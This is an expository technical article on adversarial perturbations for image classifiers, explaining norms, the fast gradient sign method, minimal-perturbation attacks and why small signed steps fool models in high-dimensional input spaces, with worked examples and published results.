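# Adversarial perturbations as a search for the worst direction in a high-dimensional input space

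## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why speak of its direction?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes its output wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a model assigns a picture a label such as "panda". Someone starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly, alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, and gets a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and made one from every image they tried.

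Random changes cause far fewer errors. One of their networks, which read handwritten digits, made no errors on its training images, even with added random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With noise three times as strong, it misread 5% of them. The perturbations they computed for that network averaged only 0.058 by the same measure, yet it misread every image. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and to define a direction we have to treat pictures as points in a space.

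### Pictures as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a vector of 3hw numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes images this way, with every number between 0 and 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels, still small for a photograph, has 150,528.

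If we treat those numbers as coordinates, the picture is a single point x. The space of all such points is the input space, and its dimension d is the number of coordinates. Editing the picture moves the point, and the perturbation δ is the arrow from the original x to the altered picture x + δ.

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. Labelling every point this way divides the input space into regions, with one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. An attack on a correctly labelled picture succeeds when it moves the picture's point across this boundary.

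The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct label y. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at p = 0.1 it is 2.3.

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a measure of its size, and researchers mostly use three norms. For example, raising one pixel's red value by 0.03, lowering its green value by 0.04 and leaving its blue value unchanged gives the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0).

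- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.04.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. A limit on ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as no change is large. A limit on ℓ1 favours big changes to a few pixels, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) compares to salt-and-pepper noise. None of the norms matches human sight well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is invisible to a person but very large in ℓ2. Researchers use these norms because they are simple and roughly right for tiny changes.

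### Two ways to pose the attack

In the budget form, the attacker fixes a maximum size ε, the budget, and does as much damage as possible within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

(They allow other sets of permitted perturbations, but a ball in some norm is the standard one.)

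Alternatively, the attacker insists on a wrong label and looks for the cheapest way to get it. This is the minimal perturbation, and it is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed. With f(x) for the label that the model returns and t for a wrong label of the attacker's choice, it reads

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every number in x + δ between 0 and 1.

If any wrong label will do, the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ y.

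An exact solution to the minimal problem would also show which budgets allow a misclassification. If the minimal perturbation for a picture has length 0.5, no budget below 0.5 allows one, and every budget from 0.5 up does. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal perturbations are good for studying how sensitive a model is, but that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget to get a confident error, and should be repeated at many budgets.

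### Length and direction

Any nonzero perturbation can be written as δ = r·u, where the unit vector u is its direction and r is its length. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) used this split to build an attack. They define r(u) as the distance from the input x to the nearest misclassified point along u, and search for the u that minimizes it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) and *GuidedRay* (2026) describe attacks in the same terms.

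Once u is fixed, the length is easy to find. Cheng and colleagues move outwards along u in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval. Twenty halvings locate the boundary to within a millionth of a step. This method can miss a boundary if the steps are large enough to skip a thin region of another class. In the budget form, finding the length is usually even easier, since the attacker will normally go as far as the budget allows.

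The direction, however, has d − 1 degrees of freedom, or 3,071 for the smallest colour picture above. *GuidedRay* narrows the choice to directions in which every input number moves by the same amount, either up or down. That still leaves 2 to the power of 3,072 candidates, a number with 925 digits. Nobody can try them all, and the experiment with random noise suggests that trying a few at random is unlikely to work. The attacker therefore needs some information about which direction to choose.

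### The input gradient

The input gradient, g, is a vector whose d entries are the rates at which the loss changes with each number in the input. If the entry for a pixel's red value is large and positive, slightly increasing that value raises the loss quickly.

Training also uses gradients of the loss, but with respect to the model's parameters θ rather than its input x. A trainer holds the data fixed and changes θ to lower the loss, while an attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to raise the same loss. Suppose a model's score is w·x, the sum of each input number times its weight. The trainer adjusts the weights using the score's gradient with respect to w, which is x, while the attacker adjusts the input using the gradient with respect to x, which is w.

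Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients in training, computes the whole vector g in one forward and one backward pass through the model. The forward pass computes the output layer by layer and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the loss and applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first, computing at each layer how fast the loss changes with that layer's inputs. The first layer's inputs are the pixel values, so the last step gives g. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that measuring g by nudging each input number in turn would take 120,001 runs of the model for a colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels, one for each number and one for the original.

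The computation needed for a full gradient does not grow with the number of inputs, except to the extent that the model itself takes more computation to run. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it at less than six times the operations of the original function, and typically two to three times. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this the "cheap gradient principle". The backward pass does need memory for stored values, but an attacker can get all 150,528 slopes with the computation of a few runs of the model.

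### Why attackers climb the loss

An attacker wants to cause an error, but maximises the cross-entropy loss as a surrogate. The error count for a single picture is 0 on one side of the decision boundary and 1 on the other, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no information about where the boundary lies. The cross-entropy loss varies continuously with the input and has a slope at nearly every point, so the attacker can follow it uphill.

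Cross-entropy loss is an imperfect stand-in for misclassification. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct label because the correct class then has more than half of the probability, but a higher loss does not necessarily mean a wrong one. The following numbers illustrate an example from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023). In a model with 1,000 classes, one perturbation spreads the probability almost evenly and leaves the correct class just ahead at 0.0011, for a loss of 6.8. Another gives 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a wrong one, for a loss of 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, even though the model still labels that input correctly and mislabels the second.

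Robey and colleagues instead maximise the margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit. The margin is positive exactly when the model errs, and it has a usable gradient. They prove that its true maximum within the perturbation budget gives an adversarial example whenever one exists. The proof does not guarantee that a gradient method will reach that maximum. With only two classes, maximising cross-entropy also maximises the margin, because the two rise and fall together.

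### What the attacker can see

This assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute g. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging the input, but this takes many queries. If the model returns only a label, this method fails because a tiny nudge almost never changes the label.

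Splitting the perturbation into length and direction helps here because the distance r(u) usually changes smoothly as u turns, even though the label jumps. An attacker can therefore measure r(u) by repeated queries and gradually improve u. Cheng and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. After about 134,000 queries, their perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.145. A white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner reached 0.101 on the same task.

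An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with two networks of the same design, trained on separate sets of digits. Perturbations made for one network gave an error rate of only 5.9% on the other. When the researchers kept the directions but enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

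It is debatable how realistic white-box attacks are. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that an intruder with access to both the model and its data stream might as well change the prediction directly. This is a fair objection to white-box attacks as a description of how real attackers behave, but it has less force when the attacks are used to measure the worst that a small change can do.

### How the gradient came into use

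The earliest attacks of this kind were on spam filters. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed from 2004 on that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. The attacks changed the words with the largest weights first. For a linear model, those weights are the gradient, though the early researchers did not need calculus to find them.

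An attacker can fool a nonlinear model without inverting its transformation of the inputs, because the gradient already shows which features to change. Some had hoped that nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of samples, and they suspected that the detector's transformation was too hard to invert. Both soon co-authored *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), which showed that nonlinear models could be evaded too.

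Their attack takes a step of fixed length along the gradient of the classifier's score, returns to the edge of the allowed region if the step went too far, and repeats. This scheme later became known as projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack continues past the decision boundary, because a slight shift in the threshold would let a defender catch a sample that had only just crossed. On PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks were harder to evade because their score was so flat far from the boundary that the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled, which had little to do with real robustness. Adding a term that pulled samples towards known harmless files let the attack make progress again on many of them.

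Szegedy and colleagues reached the same phenomenon from a different starting point. They wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and they looked for the smallest change that would turn one label into another, expecting to find visible changes to the objects. They could not solve the minimal-perturbation problem exactly, so they replaced the hard condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

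c·|δ| + L(θ, x + δ, t),

keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss here is for the wrong label t, which is why they lowered it. The constant c sets the price of size, and they searched over c for a close adversarial example. For the minimisation they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that builds up an estimate of the function's curvature from successive gradients. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, that is, bowl-shaped. For neural networks it gives only an approximation, but the approximation was good enough that people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

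L-BFGS is slow because it needs many gradients for each picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) cut the search to a single step. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient g once, then moves every input number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in g.

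## Which direction raises the loss most?

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, whereas the usual way to climb a function is to follow the gradient itself. If the loss is close to linear near x and the budget limits how much any single input coordinate can change, no permitted step raises the loss more than FGSM's. The best step is different under a different kind of budget.

### Turning the loss into a dot product

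With the parameters θ and the label y fixed, write the loss as L(x). The first-order approximation treats it as linear around x:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The dot product g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d multiplies the change in each input number by the rate at which the loss responds to it, and adds the results. L(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only needs to maximise g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For a smooth loss, this simplification introduces little error when ε is small. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the steps it gives for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 fall short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε².

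Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. Either way it adds ε|gᵢ|. The best step is therefore δ = ε sign(g), which is FGSM, and the gain is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change in one coordinate leaves less length for the rest. The dot product equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos φ, where φ is the angle between g and δ. It is largest when δ has the maximum length ε and points along g, so the best step is εg/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.

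Under an ℓ1 budget, moving input number i by one unit uses one unit of budget and raises the loss by |gᵢ|. The attacker should therefore use the whole budget on the number with the largest |gᵢ|, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞.

All three results are cases of Hölder's inequality. For any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

g·δ ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖g‖_q ≤ ε‖g‖_q.

The norm on g is the dual norm: ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, ℓ2 for ℓ2, and ℓ∞ for ℓ1. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) works out when the inequality becomes an equality, which gives one formula for the best step:

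δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

The exponent q − 1 controls how strongly the change to each input number depends on the size of its gradient entry. At q = 1 the exponent is zero, so every input number changes by the same amount. At q = 2 each change is proportional to its gradient entry. As q grows without limit, the change to every input number except the one with the largest gradient entry shrinks to zero.

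The argument holds for any norm, not just ℓp norms. Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues (2025), in *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization*, define the dual norm of g as the highest value g·v can reach when v has norm at most 1, so the best first-order gain is ε times the dual norm. They study descent, so their signs are the reverse of an attacker's. They also describe what happens when the best step is not unique. If gᵢ is zero, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change the i-th input by any amount within the budget, since the change has no first-order effect. If two entries of g tie for the largest, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can split the budget between those two inputs in any proportion.

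The same relationship between norms and steps applies to training a model. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) matches ℓ2 to ordinary gradient descent, ℓ∞ to sign descent, and ℓ1 to coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time. For attacks, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) listed all three steps a year after FGSM appeared.

### A worked example

Take an input of four numbers with gradient g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and a budget of ε = 0.1.

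- With an ℓ∞ budget, the best step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). It raises the loss by 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.12.
- With an ℓ2 budget, the gradient has length √0.5 ≈ 0.707, and the best step is about (0.085, −0.042, 0.028, −0.014). The gain is 0.0707.
- With an ℓ1 budget, the best step is (0.1, 0, 0, 0), with a gain of 0.06.

The gains per unit of budget are 1.2, 0.707 and 0.6, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of g. The table below gives the gain per unit for each direction under each budget.

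| Direction | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign vector, sign(g) | **1.2** | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gradient, g | 0.833 | **0.707** | 0.417 |
| Largest coordinate only | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

Every column has a different winner. "The optimal direction" therefore means nothing until someone names the norm.

A budget of 0.1 allows a different amount of change in each norm, so comparing gains across the table doesn't show which attack is strongest. The ℓ∞ step above, for example, has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) suggest a fairer conversion in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. If a typical input number changes by ε∞, the ℓp norm of the whole perturbation is about ε∞ times d^(1/p), so they set the budgets in that ratio. With d = 4, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets are in the ratio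 1 : 2 : 4. The gains become 1.2, 1.41 and 2.4, which reverses the table's ranking and makes the ℓ1 attack the strongest.

This ordering holds for any gradient. After the conversion, the gain is ε∞ · d times the mean of the |gᵢ| for ℓ∞, their root mean square for ℓ2, and their maximum for ℓ1. The mean never exceeds the root mean square, which never exceeds the maximum.

The choice of norm makes a large difference. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, attacked a 56-layer convolutional network that labelled 94.37% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. A sign step with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 cut its accuracy to 50.72%. A step on the single largest coordinate, with an ℓ1 budget of 8/255, left it at 94.0%. The ℓ∞ step could change all 3,072 input numbers by 8/255 each, while the ℓ1 step could change only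 one by that amount, so the result is weak evidence about which norm's steps are better chosen.

A converted ℓ1 budget would be 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, but the simple ℓ1 solution can't spend it all on one number, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and no number can change by more than 1. For a linear loss, the best response is to push the number with the largest gradient entry to the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) describes a rougher version that attackers use, which divides the budget equally among the k largest entries and skips any number that would leave its range. The sign step can stop a number at 0 or 1 without adjusting the others, because the ℓ∞ budget limits each number separately.

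### How far the sign vector is from the gradient

The alignment of a direction with g is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For the sign vector, the dot product is ‖g‖₁. Its length is √d if no entry of g is zero. So

alignment of sign(g) with g = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂).

In the example, the alignment is 1.2 / (2 × 0.707) ≈ 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees. It is 1 if all the entries of g have the same size, and it approaches 1/√d if one entry is much larger than the rest. *signSGD* (2018), which studies sign steps in training, uses the square of the alignment, 0.72 in the example, to measure how "dense" a gradient is.

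Suppose the entries of g are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average size of an entry is σ√(2/π), so when d is large, ‖g‖₁ is close to dσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√d. The alignment, ‖g‖₁/(√d‖g‖₂), is therefore close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Anderson and Berg (2017) derived this limit in *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* to explain why networks still work when their weights are rounded to +1 or −1. They note that 37 degrees is a small angle in high dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular.

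Real input gradients may not behave this way. Anderson and Berg checked their figure on the weights of a trained network, which were roughly Gaussian in every layer except the first. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) gives the limit for other distributions: the squared alignment tends to the square of the entries' average absolute value, divided by the average of their squares. The alignment is 0.87 for entries spread uniformly around zero, and 0.71 for the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, which has more entries near zero and more very large ones. So 0.80 is a reasonable default, but the alignment will be lower for a gradient concentrated on a few pixels.

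The ℓ1 step aligns much less closely with the gradient in larger spaces than in the four-number example. Its alignment is ‖g‖∞/‖g‖₂, which also happens to be 0.85 in the example but would be only about 0.07 for a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 entries.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* that the angle between the sign vector and the gradient biases attacks. They replace the sign vector with the gradient, stretched to the same ordinary length. The gradient raises the loss more at equal ordinary length, as the ℓ2 column of the table shows. But the comparison is unfair for a single step that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget, because the stretched gradient moves some numbers further than the budget allows. In the example, it would move the first number by 1.7ε. Their proposal makes more sense for attacks with many small steps, where a number can exceed its share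 in one step and still stay within the total. They report improvements of up to 27.5% in fooling models other than the one used to compute the attack, which is a different goal from raising the loss on a known model.

### Where the sign step is exact

For one kind of model, FGSM finds the true worst case. Logistic regression with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, computes a score w·x + b and converts it into a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is

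L(x) = log(1 + e^(−s)), where s = y(w·x + b).

The number s is positive when the model is right. The loss depends on the input only through s and rises whenever s falls, so maximising the loss is the same as minimising s. Because s is linear in x, the derivation above applies without approximation. The best step is δ = −εy sign(w), which lowers s by ε‖w‖₁. FGSM takes this step because the gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of −yw. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact in this case when they introduced the method.

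The first-order approximation gives the exact worst direction, even though it underestimates the increase in loss. Suppose s = 1, so the loss is 0.31, and ε‖w‖₁ = 2. The attack lowers s to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31. Extending the slope at the starting point gives a loss of only 0.85. The estimate is too low because the loss curves upward as s falls, but this curvature does not change which direction raises the loss most.

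With three or more classes, this guarantee no longer holds. The gradient is then a combination of all the classes' weight vectors, in proportions that depend on the model's probabilities. Those probabilities change as the input moves, so the best direction can change too.

### How far away is the decision boundary?

The same inequality solves the minimal-perturbation problem for a linear classifier that labels x by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to change the score by |f(x)|. A perturbation of size r can change it by at most r times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, and the steps derived above achieve that maximum. The smallest sufficient size is therefore

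r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

Suppose w = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) and the score is 0.3. The boundary is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 away in ℓ∞, 0.3/0.707 = 0.42 away in ℓ2 and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 away in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ perturbation is −0.25 · sign(w), which brings the score to zero. A slightly larger step in the same direction changes the label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the formula to several classes. Let c be the class that the model currently returns, and let each class k have its own score f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. The boundary with a rival k is the surface where f_k and f_c are equal, at a distance of

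(f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_c‖*.

The attacker computes this distance for every rival class and moves toward the nearest boundary. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up, because a class that trails by more may also close the gap faster as the input changes. Which rival is nearest can also depend on the norm. Suppose classes A and B both trail by 1, with weight differences of (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for B. B is nearer in ℓ∞ (0.5 against 1), A is nearer in ℓ1 (1 against 2), and they tie in ℓ2.

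For a nonlinear model, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) derives the same ratio as a first-order estimate: the correct class's lead divided by the dual norm of that lead's gradient. The estimate can be exact for some networks. A ReLU network, whose units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each. Petersen and Zech (2025) show in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that the linear argument still holds as long as the step to the decision boundary is shorter than the distance to the edge of the region.

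They also note that crossing the model's boundary produces an error only if the correct label stays the same, a condition the formula leaves out. Suppose the correct labels also follow a linear rule, whose weight vector is at 60 degrees to the model's. A step of length 1 directly towards the model's boundary moves x only cos 60° = 0.5 closer to the true boundary. If the step crosses the model's boundary, it produces an adversarial example as long as x started more than 0.5 from the true one. The less the model's weights resemble the true rule's, the easier this condition is to meet.

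Attacks are harder to compare because the worst direction depends on the norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked networks by applying their formula repeatedly, recomputing the gradients after each step. On a small network for handwritten digits, their perturbations averaged 0.20 times the picture's ℓ2 length, against 1.0 for FGSM. But they measured both attacks in ℓ2, for which the sign step is not designed. If the gradients were roughly Gaussian, the choice of norm would explain little of the gap, since the sign direction needs only 1/0.80 = 1.25 times the length for the same first-order gain. The choice of ε probably mattered more. They used one ε for all pictures in FGSM, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so the pictures that were easy to attack received much larger perturbations than they needed.

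### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM mostly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each. They started with logistic regression on 3s and 7s, where the attack is exact. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the same pattern for every picture of a given digit, since it depends only on sign(w). People cannot readily see that the pattern has anything to do with 3s or 7s.

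The other models had ten classes. The softmax classifier is the many-class version of logistic regression. A maxout network is a nonlinear network in which each unit returns the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds strongly only near certain stored points, and its confidence falls with distance from them.

| Model | Pictures | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
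|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These budgets are not tiny. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is a quarter of the range and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because the digits are almost purely black and white and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because preprocessing gave the images a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their well-known demonstration on a large photograph used a budget of only 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, but it used a single image and so doesn't give an error rate.

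The single sign step still sharply lowers the accuracy of newer models at smaller budgets. Korotkova and Katrutsa fine-tuned a vision transformer to 97.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and FGSM with ε = 8/255 reduced that to 22.58%. Researchers no longer consider FGSM a strong attack, though. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes it as faster than PGD but less powerful.

Logistic regression and softmax have linear scores, and they did worst of all. Their results count heavily against extreme nonlinearity as a general explanation for adversarial examples, which many researchers in 2014 suspected was the cause in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. The maxout results fit this idea, because a gradient computed once, at the original picture, was still accurate enough to fool the network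 on nine digits out of ten when each pixel was changed by a quarter of its range.

That is weaker evidence than it may appear, because FGSM succeeds whenever the loss ends up high enough, which can happen with a strongly curved function as well as a straight one. To examine the shape directly, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's logits for one digit as they varied ε along the sign direction. The curves consisted of straight pieces, but any maxout network would produce these along any line because it is built from linear functions. The same wrong labels also persisted over a wide range of ε, which is stronger evidence, but it comes from one picture.

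Failures are also ambiguous when the attack takes only one step. The maxout network still classified about 11% of the digits correctly after the attack. Perhaps no perturbation of that size would have fooled it on those digits, or perhaps one would have, but the gradient pointed in the wrong direction.

A control experiment is better evidence that direction matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another on a mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM examples. The random changes were as large as FGSM's in every pixel, yet the first network misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for the second. They argue that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it usually barely tests the model.

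The RBF network is their main evidence that less linear models resist the attack. It made many errors under attack, but its average confidence in them was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But the network was shallow and generalised poorly. When they tried deeper networks with similar units, every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its training pictures. They therefore had no accurate nonlinear model to compare with the maxout network, so they could not separate the effect of linearity from the effect of having learned less.

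## Why does a tiny step do so much in high dimensions?

The best first-order step under an ℓ∞ budget raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. This sum has one term for each input coordinate, so a small ε can produce a large total if there are enough terms. The total also depends on the size of the terms, and in most models they shrink as d grows.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the precision of digital images. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier's answer therefore should not change when every input value moves by less than that.

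A linear model may change its answer even when each input number changes by only a tiny amount ε. The step δ = ε sign(w) changes the score w·x by ε‖w‖₁ = εmd, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and d is the number of inputs. The precision of the file fixes ε, but d can grow without limit. With m = 0.1 and ε = 1/255, the score changes by 0.04 for an input of 100 numbers and by 59 for an input of 150,528.

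Goodfellow and colleagues compared this effect to "accidental steganography". Steganography hides a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear model adds up whatever part of the input aligns with its weights, even if that part is much fainter than the rest of the picture.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m shrinks as d grows, so the attacker's gain, εmd, grows more slowly than d. If a neuron has d inputs of typical size 1 and independent weights of variance v, its output has variance vd. Engineers want signals to keep the same scale from layer to layer, so they start training with v proportional to 1/d. A typical weight then has size proportional to 1/√d, and εmd grows like √d. An input with four times as many numbers therefore doubles the attacker's gain.

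### One neuron in numbers

If a single neuron has output w·x and its d weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance 1/d, the average size of a weight is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d. Changing each input by up to ε can therefore change the output by at most about 0.80ε√d.

If the signs are random instead of chosen, each input number moves up or down by ε with equal probability. The change is then a sum of d terms ±εwᵢ, which mostly cancel because about half are positive and half negative. Its mean is zero, and its variance is ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), which is close to ε² because the squared weights add up to about 1. The typical change is therefore about ε, whatever the dimension. For ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the numbers are as follows:

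| Input | d | Worst-case change | Typical change from random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.70 | 0.031 | 22 |
| 32 by 32 colour picture | 3,072 | 1.4 | 0.031 | 44 |
| 224 by 224 colour picture | 150,528 | 9.7 | 0.031 | 310 |

These figures can be compared with the size of the neuron's original output. If every input number lies between 0 and 1, the length of x is at most √d, and the output has a standard deviation of at most 1 over random choices of the weights. If that standard deviation is exactly 1 and d = 3,072, the worst-case step reverses the sign of the output for about 83% of choices of the weights. A step with random signs that changes each pixel by the same amount reverses it for about 1%.

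Trying again with new random signs hardly helps. At d = 3,072, the random sum has to land 22 standard deviations from its mean to reach even half of the worst-case change. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, shows that the chance of this is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

### Noise and attacks on trained classifiers

Trained networks show the same contrast. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split three image datasets, including Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a convolutional network on each. They also used two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each picture, they searched for the smallest successful gradient-based attack and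 measured its ℓ2 length. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length, and counted the network as fooled on that picture if any of them changed its predicted label.

The table gives their results on pictures outside the training set. The last three columns are shares of the pictures on which the attack could fool the classifier. The figures for the first three datasets are medians over the class pairs.

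| Dataset | d | Fooled by the attack | Fooled by noise at 2× the length | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | not computed | not computed | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not computed | not computed | 1.4% |

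Random noise twice as long as the attack almost never works, even with 2,000 tries per picture. On the large ImageNet photographs, even noise ten times as long as the attack rarely works. This fits the idea that a smaller share of the noise's length lies in a harmful direction as d grows, although the ImageNet networks also differ from the others in design and number of classes.

Sutton and colleagues prove a bound for the simplest case, a flat decision boundary at distance r from the input. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R ≥ r, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

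½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

The probability that random noise of a given length crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary helps to cross it, and that part is typically about 1/√d of the noise's length.

The measured rates are much higher than the bound allows. At d = 3,072 and R = 10r, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should fool the classifier on at most 0.02% of pictures, but in the experiment they fooled it on 41%. Either the real boundaries bend towards the pictures, or the attack often missed the shortest perturbation and so overstated r. The flat-boundary model explains why noise is much weaker than an attack, but it underestimates how often noise fools the classifier.

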